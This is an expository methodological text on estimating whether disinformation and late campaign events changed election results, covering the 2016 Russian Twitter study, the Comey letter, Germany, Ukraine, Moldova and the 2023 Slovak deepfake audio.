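Clinton carried states with 232 electoral votes and needed 270. Michigan and Pennsylvania would have brought her to 268, so she also needed Wisconsin. People usually say that about 78,000 votes decided the election, which is the sum of the margins in the three states. But about half that many voters switching to Clinton would have been enough, if they had switched in the right numbers in each state.

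If fake news had switched those 38,875 people to Trump in these three states and nobody anywhere else, it would have elected him while changing national vote shares by only 0.03 percentage points. If it had instead switched a million people in California, where Clinton won by more than 4 million votes, it would have changed national shares by 0.7 points without affecting who became president.

So an effect of hundredths of a percentage point could still matter. To compare it with the state margins, Allcott and Gentzkow had to assume that fake news had the same effect in every state, because their survey was too small to estimate exposure state by state. The three states cast about a tenth of the national vote, so they probably accounted for around 120 respondents.

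The whole effect is very unlikely to have fallen in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, since the stories spread on Facebook across the country. Some concentration is more plausible, either because an operation targets close states or because more people there are undecided. If exposure in the three states had been twice the national average, the break-even persuasion rate would have been half as high. An analyst would need exposure and persuasion data from those states, and a larger national survey would help only if it included enough people there.

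### Many causes of one narrow result

With margins this narrow, factors other than fake news could also pass the "but for" test. Stein, the Green Party candidate, won more votes than Trump's margin in all three states. Had she not run, Clinton would have won if she had gained 21% of Stein's voters in Michigan, 73% in Wisconsin and 89% in Pennsylvania, net of any who went to Trump. Pennsylvania's 89% would have been hard to reach, because many of those voters might have stayed at home. The Libertarian, Gary Johnson, also won more votes than the margin in each state, and a net gain of 30% of his voters would have been enough in all three.

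An event can pass the "but for" test without being the main cause of the result. Suppose Jones beat Smith by 10,000 votes. The forged letter added 12,000 votes to Jones's margin, rain in Smith's strongholds added 15,000, and a popular promise to cut taxes added 300,000. If any one of the three had not happened, Smith would have won, even though the promise added 25 times as many votes to the margin as the letter. Because the test gives the same answer for all three, judging how important the letter was requires an estimate of its effect in votes.

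The test can also miss causes. Suppose Jones wins by 15,000 votes after an influence operation releases a forged letter and a fake video, each of which adds 12,000 votes to the margin. With only one of them, Jones would still have won by 3,000, but with neither, Jones would have lost by 9,000. By this test, neither disinformation event changed the outcome, even though the operation as a whole did. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that there were more causes than the result needed, so none was necessary by itself.

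An analyst who tests an operation's releases one at a time could therefore find that no single release changed the outcome and wrongly conclude that the operation made no difference. Adding up the separate estimates can also mislead, because some voters may be counted twice. If mostly the same people believed the letter and the video, the two together moved fewer than 24,000 votes, and Jones might have won even without the operation.

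## Panel surveys linked to records of exposure

Researchers have to observe voters to find out whether a disinformation event moved enough votes to change the winner. For an online influence operation, the most direct way to do this is a panel survey linked to records of exposure. In a panel survey, researchers question the same people two or more times. Here they also examine those people's social media accounts to see how much of the operation's material could have reached them.

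The design has five steps:

1. Before the campaign, ask people which candidate they prefer and what they think about the main issues, and get permission to examine their accounts.
2. Collect the posts that could have appeared in each person's feed during the campaign.
3. Check those posts against the platform's list of covert accounts and count the matches.
4. Question the same people again just before and just after the vote.
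5. Compare the changes in people who had many matching posts in their feeds with the changes in people who had few or none.

The first round of questions matters because covert posts don't reach people at random. Suppose an operation promotes Jones and a survey gives these invented results:

| Respondents | Support for Jones before | Support for Jones after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert posts in their feeds | 40% | 45% | +5 points |
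| No covert posts in their feeds | 30% | 34% | +4 points |

A single survey after the campaign would show Jones 11 points more popular among people who had received the posts than among people who had not. But the gap was already 10 points before the campaign began, so the estimated effect is 1 point.

Comparing changes removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same, such as lifelong party loyalty, but not of things that change. Someone who loses a job in June might turn to Jones and start following Jones's most vocal supporters, some of whom repost the covert accounts. That person's exposure and vote would then change together even if the posts had no effect. The 1 point is the effect of the operation only if both groups would otherwise have moved towards Jones by the same amount.

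### Who received Russian posts in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* to study the Internet Research Agency, an organisation in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government. Its employees posed as Americans on social media during the 2016 presidential campaign. American investigators concluded that the employees were trying to help Trump and deepen political divisions.

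The polling company YouGov questioned 1,496 American users of Twitter (now X) in three waves, the first in April 2016, before the parties had settled on their nominees, and the last in late October. After the election, it asked them whether they had voted and for whom. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the eight months before the election, covering every account the respondents followed. They had not planned to study Russian interference, but after Twitter released a list of the covert Russian accounts, they could search for those accounts in the data they already had.

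By their estimate, 63% of American Twitter users, or 32 million people, could have seen at least one of the agency's posts, though most could have seen very few. Respondents' feeds contained roughly 677,000 of these posts, and the last column shows the average for each of three groups of respondents.

| Respondents, by exposure | Share of all exposures | Average posts per person in eight months |
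|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (15 people) | 70% | About 31,600 |
| Next 9% (135 people) | 28% | About 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% (1,346 people) | 2% | About 10 |

In the last month of the campaign, respondents' feeds contained an average of about 4 posts a day from the agency, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median respondent had none from the agency.

An operation can still do harm when exposure to it is concentrated among a few people. One per cent of American Twitter users is about 510,000 people, and Clinton would have become president if 38,875 voters had switched to her in the right three states. However, if Twitter users were spread across the country in the same way as votes, the most exposed 1% in Wisconsin numbered only about 11,000. Clinton needed 11,375 voters to switch there, so this group could not have decided the state even if the posts had turned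 every one of them from Clinton to Trump.

Hardly any of the heavily exposed users can have been Clinton supporters to begin with. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many posts from the Internet Research Agency in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Eady and colleagues also checked whether exposure was high among strong Democrats, since the agency may have wanted to put left-wing voters off Clinton, and found no sign that it was.

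### The estimated effect in votes

Eady and colleagues measured changes in the vote by giving each respondent a score. Respondents who preferred Clinton in April and voted for Trump in November scored +1, those who switched from Trump to Clinton scored −1, and everyone else scored 0. The researchers then estimated how much the average score would have differed if nobody had received any of the agency's posts.

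The estimated difference was 0.18 percentage points in Clinton's favour, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points in her favour to 0.78 points in Trump's. The table applies these figures to all 51 million American Twitter users.

| | Effect per 100 users | Net switches | Change in the national margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 1.15 to Clinton | 587,000 to Clinton | 1.17 million towards Clinton |
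| Estimate | 0.18 to Clinton | 92,000 to Clinton | 184,000 towards Clinton |
| Upper end | 0.78 to Trump | 398,000 to Trump | 796,000 towards Trump |

These vote totals are probably too large, because people who answer political surveys tend to vote more than other people. Even so, they show that a null result can fail to rule out a large effect, since the upper end is about ten times the number of switches that decided the election.

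Whether 398,000 switches would have changed the winner depends on where they happened. If they were spread evenly across the country, about 14,000 were in Michigan, 18,000 in Pennsylvania and 8,700 in Wisconsin. Without them, Clinton would have won Michigan, where she needed 5,353, but she would still have lost Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, where she needed 22,147, and therefore the presidency.

The method used earlier for the forged letter gives a rough probability here too. The 90% interval implies a standard error of about 0.59 points. Assuming the true effect is normally distributed around the estimate, the chance that it was large enough to flip all three states is about 2% if it was the same everywhere, and about 12% if it was twice as strong in those states as nationally. Both figures account only for sampling error, and would be wrong if something else affected both exposure and votes.

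Eady and colleagues made a simpler comparison. The change in Trump's vote was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations, and they gave his closest margin as 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. Michigan and Pennsylvania were closer, but Wisconsin is still a sensible benchmark because Clinton needed all three states to win. The two percentages are not directly comparable. Each switched vote moves the margin by two, so the effect on the margin among Twitter users is double the effect on Trump's vote. But only about a fifth of adults used Twitter, which reduces the statewide effect by more than the doubling increases it. The conclusion that the posts probably did not decide the election holds after both corrections.

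The scoring could also, by itself, make the posts look as if they helped Clinton. People who already preferred Trump in April had the most exposure, and they could score 0 or −1 but never +1. The researchers therefore ran a second analysis that accounted for each person's April preference, and the results were much the same. Two other measures of candidate preference, one of which counted Clinton supporters who stayed at home or chose a third party, also gave estimates near zero.

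The results for attitudes were similar. Respondents gave their positions on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and on a left-right scale. They also said where they thought each candidate stood. Because the lack of significant results could simply have meant that the sample was too small, Eady and colleagues tested whether they could reject an effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations, a size researchers usually call small. They could do so for 17 of the 18 outcomes.

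### Effects that the comparison misses

This design detects an effect only if it makes exposed people change differently from everyone else. If a newspaper quoted one of the agency's posts and millions of people read the article, the article might have influenced respondents regardless of what was in their Twitter feeds, and the comparison would show no difference between them. The same is true if an exposed voter persuaded a friend who had seen none of the posts.

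Joshua Tucker, who co-wrote the study, described these gaps in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*. The data include retweets, so they capture a post from "Ten GOP", a fake account posing as Tennessee Republicans, when members of Trump's campaign retweeted it. They don't include copies of the same post on Facebook or in the news. They also don't cover the hacked Democratic emails, and Tucker warned against drawing conclusions about those from a study of tweets.

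The Twitter study leaves out Facebook, which estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen the agency's content over two years. Tucker suspected that some of the findings would also hold for Facebook, but his team had no comparable data.

Eady and colleagues also suggest that the agency may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had succeeded. People who believed that a few Russians could swing one presidential election might have found it easier to believe that someone had stolen the next. Tucker described this as speculation, and a survey that ended in November 2016 cannot test it.

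### Potential exposure and actual exposure

Twitter never gave researchers records of which posts each user saw, so Eady and colleagues counted posts that could have appeared in a user's feed. Tucker gave the example of a person who follows ten accounts and logs in every day, and so sees nearly everything. Someone who follows 10,000 accounts and logs in once a month sees very little of what the count includes. The 15 most exposed respondents could have seen an average of more than 130 Russian posts a day, and they can hardly have read them all.

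The count is therefore an upper limit on exposure, as Tucker said, but not on how persuasive the posts were. Suppose covert posts change the votes of 2% of the people who see them, and only half of the people with such posts in their feeds see any. Comparing people with and without the posts in their feeds would show an effect of 1%, half the true effect on viewers. The total number of changed votes would still be right, because 1% of everyone with the posts in their feeds equals 2% of the half who saw them. This error therefore matters much more for judging how persuasive the posts were than for judging whether they changed who won.

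Errors in the other direction are more serious. If Twitter failed to identify some of the agency's accounts, people who saw only those accounts would count as unexposed. Any effect on them would make the two groups look more alike, and the estimated number of changed votes would be too low. Eady and colleagues could not check Twitter's list because the company has not explained in detail how it identified the accounts.

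Platforms can measure exposure much better than outsiders can. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, and used its records of what people viewed to study 49 networks of accounts that had hidden who was behind them. Some networks had political aims, and others used politics to make money.

At least 37 million American adults on Facebook, 15% of its active users, saw something from these networks between June 2020 and February 2021. Exposure was again very uneven, with the most exposed 1% of users accounting for 55% of the views. Among people who saw any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up on average 0.3% of the political content they viewed. Three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, largely because users unconnected to the networks reshared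 their posts. The Russian posts on Twitter in 2016 also reached people mainly through retweets by ordinary users.

These are the best exposure figures for any operation in this section, but Appel and colleagues did not measure votes. They also depended on Meta to find the networks.

Researchers can also record people's web browsing, which captures the pages they open whether or not a platform cooperates. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, analysed 7.5 million website visits by 1,151 American adults. They estimated that 26% of Americans visited an untrustworthy website during the 2020 election, down from 44% in 2016. Browsing records are good evidence that someone opened a false story, but they can omit headlines the person read in a social media feed without clicking.

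### Russian accounts in late 2017

An earlier panel study also found no effect, but its evidence is much weaker. *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. YouGov surveyed them in October and November 2017, originally for an experiment on following accounts from the opposing party.

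Bail and colleagues measured interaction with the agency's accounts, which included liking or retweeting a post, following an account, or following someone who mentioned one. About 19% of respondents had interacted with the agency at some point. To measure change, the researchers needed people who first did so between the two surveys, and they found only 44. They compared this group with 1,106 people who had not interacted with the agency by the second survey.

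They looked at six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- whether they would mind having its members as relatives, friends or colleagues
- how liberal or conservative they called themselves
- their views on ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- how many of those accounts shared their party's views

None of the six changed significantly more among the 44 than among the others. The survey did not ask about voting, and it took place a year after the presidential election.

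One group had only 44 people, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. A simple comparison involving a group this size has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which political advertisements changed people's views on issues by about 0.01 standard deviations. Russian posts could have been many times as persuasive as those advertisements and this survey would still have missed the effect.

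Bail and colleagues partly addressed this with other YouGov surveys conducted between February 2016 and April 2018, which included 213 people who had interacted with the agency. They again found no significant change, even among those who had done so three or more times. The larger sample reduces the margin of error for a simple comparison to about 0.15 standard deviations, but the only outcome available was a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. People rarely change their position on such a scale, and they can change their vote without doing so.

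The measure of exposure also missed retweets of the agency's posts by accounts that respondents followed, because Twitter had deleted those retweets. The researchers thought this was unlikely to affect their findings, partly because retweets were much less common than mentions in their data. In the 2016 data, however, retweets accounted for 75% to 80% of exposure by election day. If 2017 was similar, some of the 1,106 people in the comparison group had probably received Russian posts too, which would push the estimates towards zero.

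The study is more convincing about why few people were open to change. The respondents most likely to interact with the agency followed mainly political accounts from their own side, were very interested in politics and used Twitter often. Such people usually have firm opinions already. Interactions with the agency also made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

People who encounter covert accounts differ from people who don't, which is a problem for the estimates. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* makes this objection. It also cites a working paper with a different result. Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's automated accounts contacted them, but this is also a correlation.

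### Belief and votes in Germany

One panel study linked disinformation to votes. For *Mistrust, Disinforming News, and Vote Choice* (2020), Zimmermann and Kohring surveyed 989 Germans three times around the parliamentary election of September 2017, about two months before, three weeks before and just after. They showed people 19 false headlines that had circulated online, most of them hostile to migrants or to established politicians, and asked whether they had come across each claim and how true they thought it was, from 0 (certainly false) to 4 (certainly true). They did not examine anyone's social media accounts.

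In the main result, people who had initially planned to vote for the CDU/CSU, Chancellor Angela Merkel's conservative bloc, were 30 percentage points less likely to do so for each additional point of belief in the false headlines. They were also 9.9 points more likely to vote for the AfD, a right-wing populist party, and 10.5 points more likely to vote for the Social Democrats, Merkel's coalition partners. Both increases were right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. Among supporters of other parties, belief made no significant difference to voting for the AfD.

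Zimmermann and Kohring concluded that disinformation drove voters to the AfD. But anger about migration could have made people both believe the false stories and leave Merkel's CDU/CSU. The invented figures below describe 200 people who all said in July that they would vote for the CDU/CSU. Believing the stories has no effect on how any of them vote.

| | Believe the stories | Of these, switch to the AfD | Do not believe them | Of these, switch to the AfD |
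|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry about migration | 30 | 15 (50%) | 10 | 5 (50%) |
| Not angry | 20 | 1 (5%) | 140 | 7 (5%) |
| **All** | **50** | **16 (32%)** | **150** | **12 (8%)** |

Believers switch four times as often as non-believers only because more of them were angry to start with. Asking people in July how they intended to vote does not solve this problem, because all 200 gave the same answer.

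Zimmermann and Kohring knew about this risk and concede that their measure of belief may partly reflect hostility to foreigners. They adjusted for political ideology, trust in politics and the media, and belief in headlines they had invented themselves. The invented stories had never circulated, so they could not have changed anyone's vote, and belief in them measures a general readiness to accept such claims. But this measure is imperfect, so adjusting for it removes only part of the difference between angry voters and others.

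Another precaution was to estimate the effect on votes only among people who said they remembered at least one of the false stories that had actually circulated. This helps less than it appears to, because that group probably includes many people who had never seen one. On average, people said they had come across 11.5% of the circulated stories, but also 10.9% of the stories invented for the survey. Nearly all of the apparent exposure could therefore be false memory, as it was in Allcott and Gentzkow's American survey.

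The gain for the Social Democrats is also hard to explain, because stories attacking migrants and established politicians would not obviously send voters to a centre-left party in government. Zimmermann and Kohring suggest that moderate voters who blamed Merkel saw the Social Democrats' candidate as a way to replace her. That is plausible, but such voters might have wanted to replace her without believing any false stories. Among right-leaning CDU/CSU supporters, the link with the AfD was stronger and the link with the Social Democrats almost disappeared. This pattern could result from either the false stories or existing discontent with Merkel.

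The result also seems to depend on how the researchers analysed the data. Kohring's *A Panel Survey on the Antecedents and Consequences of Fake News Believability*, presented in June 2018, reported that among the same 989 people, belief in fake news "did not predict individual vote choice". The later article used a more elaborate model and reached the opposite conclusion. That model estimated a separate effect for each combination of original preference and final vote, and with that many estimates, one or two could easily look significant by chance.

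Prior leaning probably explains much of the link between belief and votes, although the survey cannot rule out that the stories swayed some wavering voters. A separate study by a Berlin think tank also found that far-right voters were more likely to believe false stories (Scott, 2017, *Far-right German voters more likely to believe fake news, study says*). Its researchers suggested that the stories may have reinforced views people already held.

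Even if the estimate is correct, the stories did not put the AfD into parliament. The party won 12.6% of the vote and needed 5%. About a third of voters supported the CDU/CSU. If all of them had believed the stories one point more strongly, the AfD would have gained about 3 percentage points, far less than the 7.6 points by which it cleared the threshold.

### Posts in Moldova's 2024 election

Some researchers study what people post instead of how they vote, because posts are easier to collect. Piras, Rahmoun and Zheleva (2026), in *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election*, examined the contest between the pro-European president, Maia Sandu, and Alexandr Stoianoglo, who had the support of a party with traditional links to Russia. They used an AI model to label posts on X as for or against Europe and for or against Russia. Then they estimated whether users became more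 likely to express a position after accounts they had previously retweeted did so.

The study examines influence between users, whether or not their accounts belonged to a covert campaign. Its outcome is also only distantly related to votes. About three quarters of the posts on X were in English, 7% were in Romanian and 3% in Russian, so many of the people posting probably could not vote in Moldova. The data end on 25 October, before the run-off that Sandu won.

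| Position | Estimated increase in the chance of posting it | Posts with earlier exposure | Posts without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Europe | 21.8 points (± 3.4) | 614 | 703 |
| Anti-Europe | 25.1 points (± 4.3) | 160 | 1,157 |
| Anti-Russia | 25.3 points (± 2.1) | 840 | 477 |
| Pro-Russia | 51.7 points (± 0.02) | 21 | 1,296 |

The pro-Russian estimate is the largest and looks by far the most precise, but it is based on only 21 exposed posts, and one user could have written several of them.

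Piras and colleagues ran their model ten times on the same data with different random starting points, and the ± figures are the standard deviations of the ten results. A tiny figure means that the ten results were nearly the same. It doesn't measure how much the estimate might have changed with a different set of 21 posts. Even a simple percentage based on 21 independent posts can have a standard error of about 11 points, more than 500 times the figure of 0.02. The researchers do advise caution about this estimate because the exposed group is so small.

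The larger groups have problems too. People tend to retweet accounts they already agree with, so someone who has retweeted pro-Russian accounts is more likely to post pro-Russian views even if exposure has no effect. Piras and colleagues tried to correct for this by adjusting for the content and emotional tone of posts, but they included the text of the post whose position they were trying to explain. If exposure changed what someone wrote, the change would appear in that text, so adjusting for it could remove or distort the effect they wanted to measure.

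## Comparing voters and places the event did not reach

A panel survey depends on people revealing what they saw and how they voted. Researchers can instead use ordinary polls or official results to compare voters the event could have influenced with voters it could not, because they had already voted or were out of its range. If the two groups behaved differently, and only the event explains the difference, that difference is its effect. The simplest version compares the electorate after the event with the same electorate a few days earlier.

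### Polls before and after the Comey letter

On 28 October 2016, eleven days before the presidential election, FBI director James Comey told Congress in a letter that the bureau had found more emails that seemed relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton's private server. On 6 November he announced that they warranted no new action against her. The letter was sudden and late, though it was not disinformation, and researchers have studied its effect more closely than that of any fake video.

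The argument that the Comey letter cost Clinton the presidency rests mainly on polls. The forecasting site FiveThirtyEight put her national lead at 5.9 points just after midnight on 28 October and at 2.9 points a week later, according to *The Evidence That the Comey Letter Threw the Election Is Overwhelming*, a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. Trump won each of the three decisive states by less than 0.8 points. If the letter caused at least a third of that fall in Clinton's lead, and the effect lasted until election day and was the same in every state, it changed who became president.

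Some polls published after the Comey letter contained only interviews from before it. *There's Reason to Be Skeptical of a Comey Effect*, from the New York Times's Upshot section, cites the section's own Florida poll, which had Trump four points ahead. Interviewing ended the night before the letter, but the newspaper published the result two days after it. An analyst who sorted polls by publication date would have wrongly counted this one as evidence of a Comey effect. None of the sixteen national polls conducted entirely between 23 October and the letter gave Clinton a six-point lead.

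*An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017) is a committee's report for the pollsters' association AAPOR. The committee averaged five national tracking polls and found that Clinton's support began to fall around 24 or 25 October. Because each day's figure included interviews from earlier days, the real decline probably began on 22 or 23 October. The committee also analysed every national public poll since 1 September, allowing for the trend over time and for differences in method. It estimated that the letter immediately reduced Clinton's support by about 2 points, but that her support recovered somewhat before election day. It concluded that there was "at best mixed evidence" that the letter had decided the race. Another analysis of the national polls, reported in the Star Tribune, attributed the changes in support largely to other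 factors.

Exit polls give some support to the opposite view. In Wisconsin, the 14% of voters who said they had decided in the last week chose Trump by 59% to 30%. Kennedy and colleagues calculate that if late deciders had split evenly, Clinton might have won Wisconsin and Florida, which would have given her 271 electoral votes, one more than she needed. But people who decided after the letter did not necessarily decide because of it. Nationally, late deciders split almost evenly, 45% for Trump and 42% for Clinton, which is a little surprising if they were reacting to a story that led the national news.

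Polls taken before and after the letter therefore can't show whether it changed the outcome. A one-point effect in the right states would have been decisive, and these polls are too imprecise to distinguish an effect that small from none.

### When the people answering the poll change

Polls can also swing when hardly anyone has changed their mind. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) examines the first debate of the 2012 presidential campaign, after which Barack Obama's 51–42 lead over Mitt Romney in Pew Research Center polls became a 46–46 tie. But the share of respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, while the share who said they had voted for John McCain rose from 32% to 37%. Since the debate could not have changed how people voted four years earlier, either some people's memories had changed or the second poll had reached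 more Republicans.

To find out which, Gelman and colleagues used a panel of 83,283 people who answered questions through the Xbox gaming service and had stated their party, ideology and past vote before the debate. When the researchers adjusted only for demographics such as age, sex and education, as most pollsters do, Obama's support fell six points in four days. When they also adjusted for the political answers, it fell two or three points. Around the debate, 0.5% of the panel switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% switched the other way. Most of the apparent swing occurred because Democrats were less willing to answer surveys after their candidate debated poorly.

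YouGov's *We think that weighting to past vote is important* reports the same pattern after the Comey letter. When YouGov re-interviewed people who had already stated a preference, almost all still supported the same candidate, and the few changes roughly cancelled out. But Clinton's supporters responded at a rate 3% lower than Trump's.

A small difference like that has a large effect on the measured lead. Suppose Clinton really leads by 48% to 44%, with 8% for others, and then 3% of her supporters stop answering polls. Her share among those who still answer falls to 47.2% and Trump's rises to 44.6%. Her lead drops from 4 points to 2.6, though no voter has changed sides. That 1.4-point drop is nearly half of the fall that FiveThirtyEight recorded.

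YouGov published these results a week before the election, so they could not capture any later effect. It also overestimated Clinton's margin, expecting her to win by about as much as Obama had in 2012. If people who stop answering polls are also less likely to vote, part of the phantom swing would be real. Gelman and colleagues considered this possibility for 2012 but thought it speculative, because Democrats were answering at their usual rate again within three weeks.

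### Difference-in-differences

Official results don't depend on who answers a survey. If some people vote before an event and others after it, researchers can compare how each group's vote changed since the previous election, much as the panel studies compared changes in exposed and unexposed people. They call this method difference-in-differences. Here are invented figures for the forged letter about Smith, supposing it appeared partway through early voting.

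| Share of the vote for Smith's party | Previous election | This election | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who voted before the letter's release date | 52% | 50% | −2 points |
| People who voted after it | 47% | 42% | −5 points |

Subtracting 2 from 5 gives an estimated effect of 3 points, much less than the 8-point gap between the two groups in this election.

The calculation assumes that without the letter, Smith would have lost 2 points among the later voters too. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. It fails if different kinds of people vote early in the two elections. If Smith's party persuaded thousands of its supporters to vote early this time, its share would rise among early voters and fall among later ones, and researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the difference to the letter.

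The best-known use of this comparison concerns the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, three days before a general election that the governing conservatives lost to the Socialists. The economist José Montalvo compared people voting in Spain with Spaniards living abroad, who had voted before the attack. He found that the bombings hurt the governing party, as McCrary (2025) notes in *Leveraging an October Surprise to Estimate Coattail Effects*. The key assumption is again parallel trends. If a domestic issue was already turning voters in Spain against the government, and emigrants cared less about it, the estimated effect of the bombings would include the effect of that issue.

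The estimate also covers everything that happened in those three days. The government first blamed the Basque separatist group ETA for an attack that Islamists had carried out, and many Spaniards believed the government was hiding the truth. Comparing votes cast before and after 11 March cannot separate anger about the bombings from anger about the false attribution.

*War, Terrorism and Elections*, published by the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, concludes that the change of government required an existing desire for change, Spain's involvement in the Iraq war, and the bombings, and that manipulation of information by the government and its opponents reinforced these three factors. It estimates that the bombings brought out 1.7 million people who had not planned to vote. If the paper's conclusion is right, both the bombings and the decision to send troops to Iraq pass the "but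 for" test.

### Early voting and the Comey letter

McCrary applied the same idea to the Comey letter. In 35 states, early voting had begun before the letter came out on 28 October, so some people there had voted without knowing about it. Hardly anyone in the other states had. McCrary compared the two groups of states across 2,891 counties, using the 2012 election as the baseline.

Where early voting had not begun, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 3.2 points more than elsewhere, and the Democratic share fell 2 points more. Turnout did not change significantly. These estimates suggest that the letter moved the margin about 5 points toward Trump, far more than he needed to win.

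The 5-point estimate is probably too large. Many people in the early-voting states voted after the letter, so the comparison captures only part of its effect. If half of the voters in those states had already voted, the letter would have had to shift the margin by about 10 points among people who knew about it to produce a 5-point difference. If only a quarter had, the shift would have had to be about 20 points. Clinton's lead in the national polls fell by at most 3 points, and some of that fall began before the letter.

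The more likely explanation is that the two sets of states were diverging anyway. Trump made large gains in Michigan and Pennsylvania, which were both in the group without early voting before the letter. However, McCrary found no significant divergence beforehand in campaign spending, voters' stated intentions or betting prices, and the result held after McCrary adjusted for the share of white residents without a degree. It disappeared when McCrary reran the analysis as if the shock had come on the date of a debate or an earlier scandal. These checks make the design more credible, but they don't explain how the letter could have had an effect of 10 points or more that the polls missed. Sampling error may account for some of the discrepancy, since the 95% interval for the Democratic loss includes zero.

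McCrary found a smaller and more believable effect in North Carolina, which publishes daily counts of early voters by registered party. After the letter, Democrats' share of those voters was 2.3 points lower than the 2012 pattern would suggest. The counts don't record whom people voted for, and some of the missing Democrats may have voted on election day instead.

### Television signals and languages

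Some events or media reach one place and not another for reasons unrelated to politics. Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, used the uneven reach of Russian analogue television in Ukraine. A household's reception depended on physical factors such as its distance from a transmitter and the terrain between them, so Russian news could be available in one village but not in an otherwise similar one.

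Using detailed local election results and their own survey, Peisakhin and Rozenas estimated that Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates in Ukraine's 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. It appeared to do so by persuading viewers, not by getting more pro-Russian voters to the polls. This result matters because skeptics had argued that openly biased media are ineffective or even backfire.

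In *When does Russian propaganda work*, Peisakhin and Rozenas explain that the broadcasts' effect depended on what viewers already believed, and that they pushed people on each side further apart. The broadcasts therefore produced both a substantial average gain for pro-Russian parties and a backlash among some viewers.

Cantarella, Fraccaroli and Volpe used differences in language, rather than terrain, to study the effect of fake news in Trentino-Alto Adige/South Tyrol, a region of northern Italy where some communities speak mainly Italian and others mainly German. Italian fake news was much less likely to reach the German speakers. The researchers compared municipalities' votes for populist parties in 2013 and 2018 and found that exposure to fake news increased those votes, but that less than half of the correlation between exposure and populist voting was causal. The rest arose because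 people who already favoured populist parties were more likely to encounter the stories, the same problem that made the German survey of beliefs and votes hard to interpret.

Language groups are a riskier comparison than television signals. German speakers in the region have their own parties and newspapers, and they may have responded differently to the main issues of 2018, such as immigration, even without fake news.

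Neither study measures the effect of a single event. Ukrainian viewers could watch Russian channels every night for years, and the Italian estimate covers a stream of stories. Dividing the total effect by the number of broadcasts or stories would not give the effect of one, because repetition may make a message more convincing, or the first few may account for most of the effect. The studies do make it harder to argue that one-sided or false media never change votes.

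A single viral video rarely leaves an unexposed group for comparison. It reaches every part of a country at about the same time, in a language nearly everyone understands, and people who miss it may hear about it from others. That usually leaves timing as the only basis for comparison.

### The fake audio before Slovakia's 2023 election

Two days before Slovakia's election on 30 September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. Both immediately said it was false. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reported in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that it spread on social networks and by chain email, and that tens of thousands of people heard it. The recording appeared during a legally required pause in election coverage, which made it harder for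 the media to correct. Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won the election.

Some journalists concluded that the recording was the reason for the election result. In *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023), the magazine The Dial wrote that a digitally altered video had "swung" the election. Afifi, in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, asserts that the audio played a key role in mobilising disenchanted voters, but calls the analysis speculative because the data were not available.

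One argument for this claim was that Šimečka had led in the exit polls and then lost, but the gap between the polls and the official count is an error in the polls and is not evidence about the recording's effect. Exit polls question people who have just voted, and the recording had appeared two days earlier, so any votes Šimečka lost because of it would have affected the polls and the count alike. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) suggests that the error arose because Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, a form of differential response that can mislead on election day too.

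De Nadal and Jančárik offer several other explanations for Fico's victory. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Pro-Russian websites had been active since at least 2010, many Slovaks felt a long-standing affinity with Russia, and support for Ukraine was weakening. These conditions weigh against the idea that the recording alone explains the result. They don't show that Fico would have won without it, because a fake confession might work unusually well in a country so ready to believe in rigged elections. De Nadal and Jančárik call Slovakia fertile ground for the deepfake, and they don't estimate the recording's effect on the vote.

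The margin is better evidence. Fico's party finished about 5 percentage points, or roughly 148,000 votes, ahead of Progressive Slovakia. To account for that lead, the recording would have had to move about 74,000 voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Fico's party. If 100,000 voters heard it, about three in four would have had to switch. But the audience may have been much larger. The recording circulated on Telegram and was shared by prominent politicians, including the former Supreme Court president Štefan Harabin, who had more than 10,000 followers there. There is no public count of how many people learned of it through forwarded messages and private conversations. Slovakia also elects its parliament by proportional representation, so the choice of government depended on which smaller parties won seats and whom they joined. A smaller shift in votes might have changed that choice.

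Researchers could have tested the claim with data that nobody collected in time:

- repeated interviews with the same voters just before 28 September and just after the election, asking whether and when they had heard the recording
- counts of how often people forwarded and played it in messaging apps, by district
- the results of votes that people had cast before it appeared, such as postal votes, with the same figures from the previous election

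These comparisons might have missed a small effect, but a panel survey would have shown whether Šimečka had lost tens of thousands of supporters in two days. Without such data, there is no good evidence that the recording swung the election. The margin makes it unlikely that the recording alone put Fico's party ahead of Šimečka's.

### Could early votes test the Texas video?

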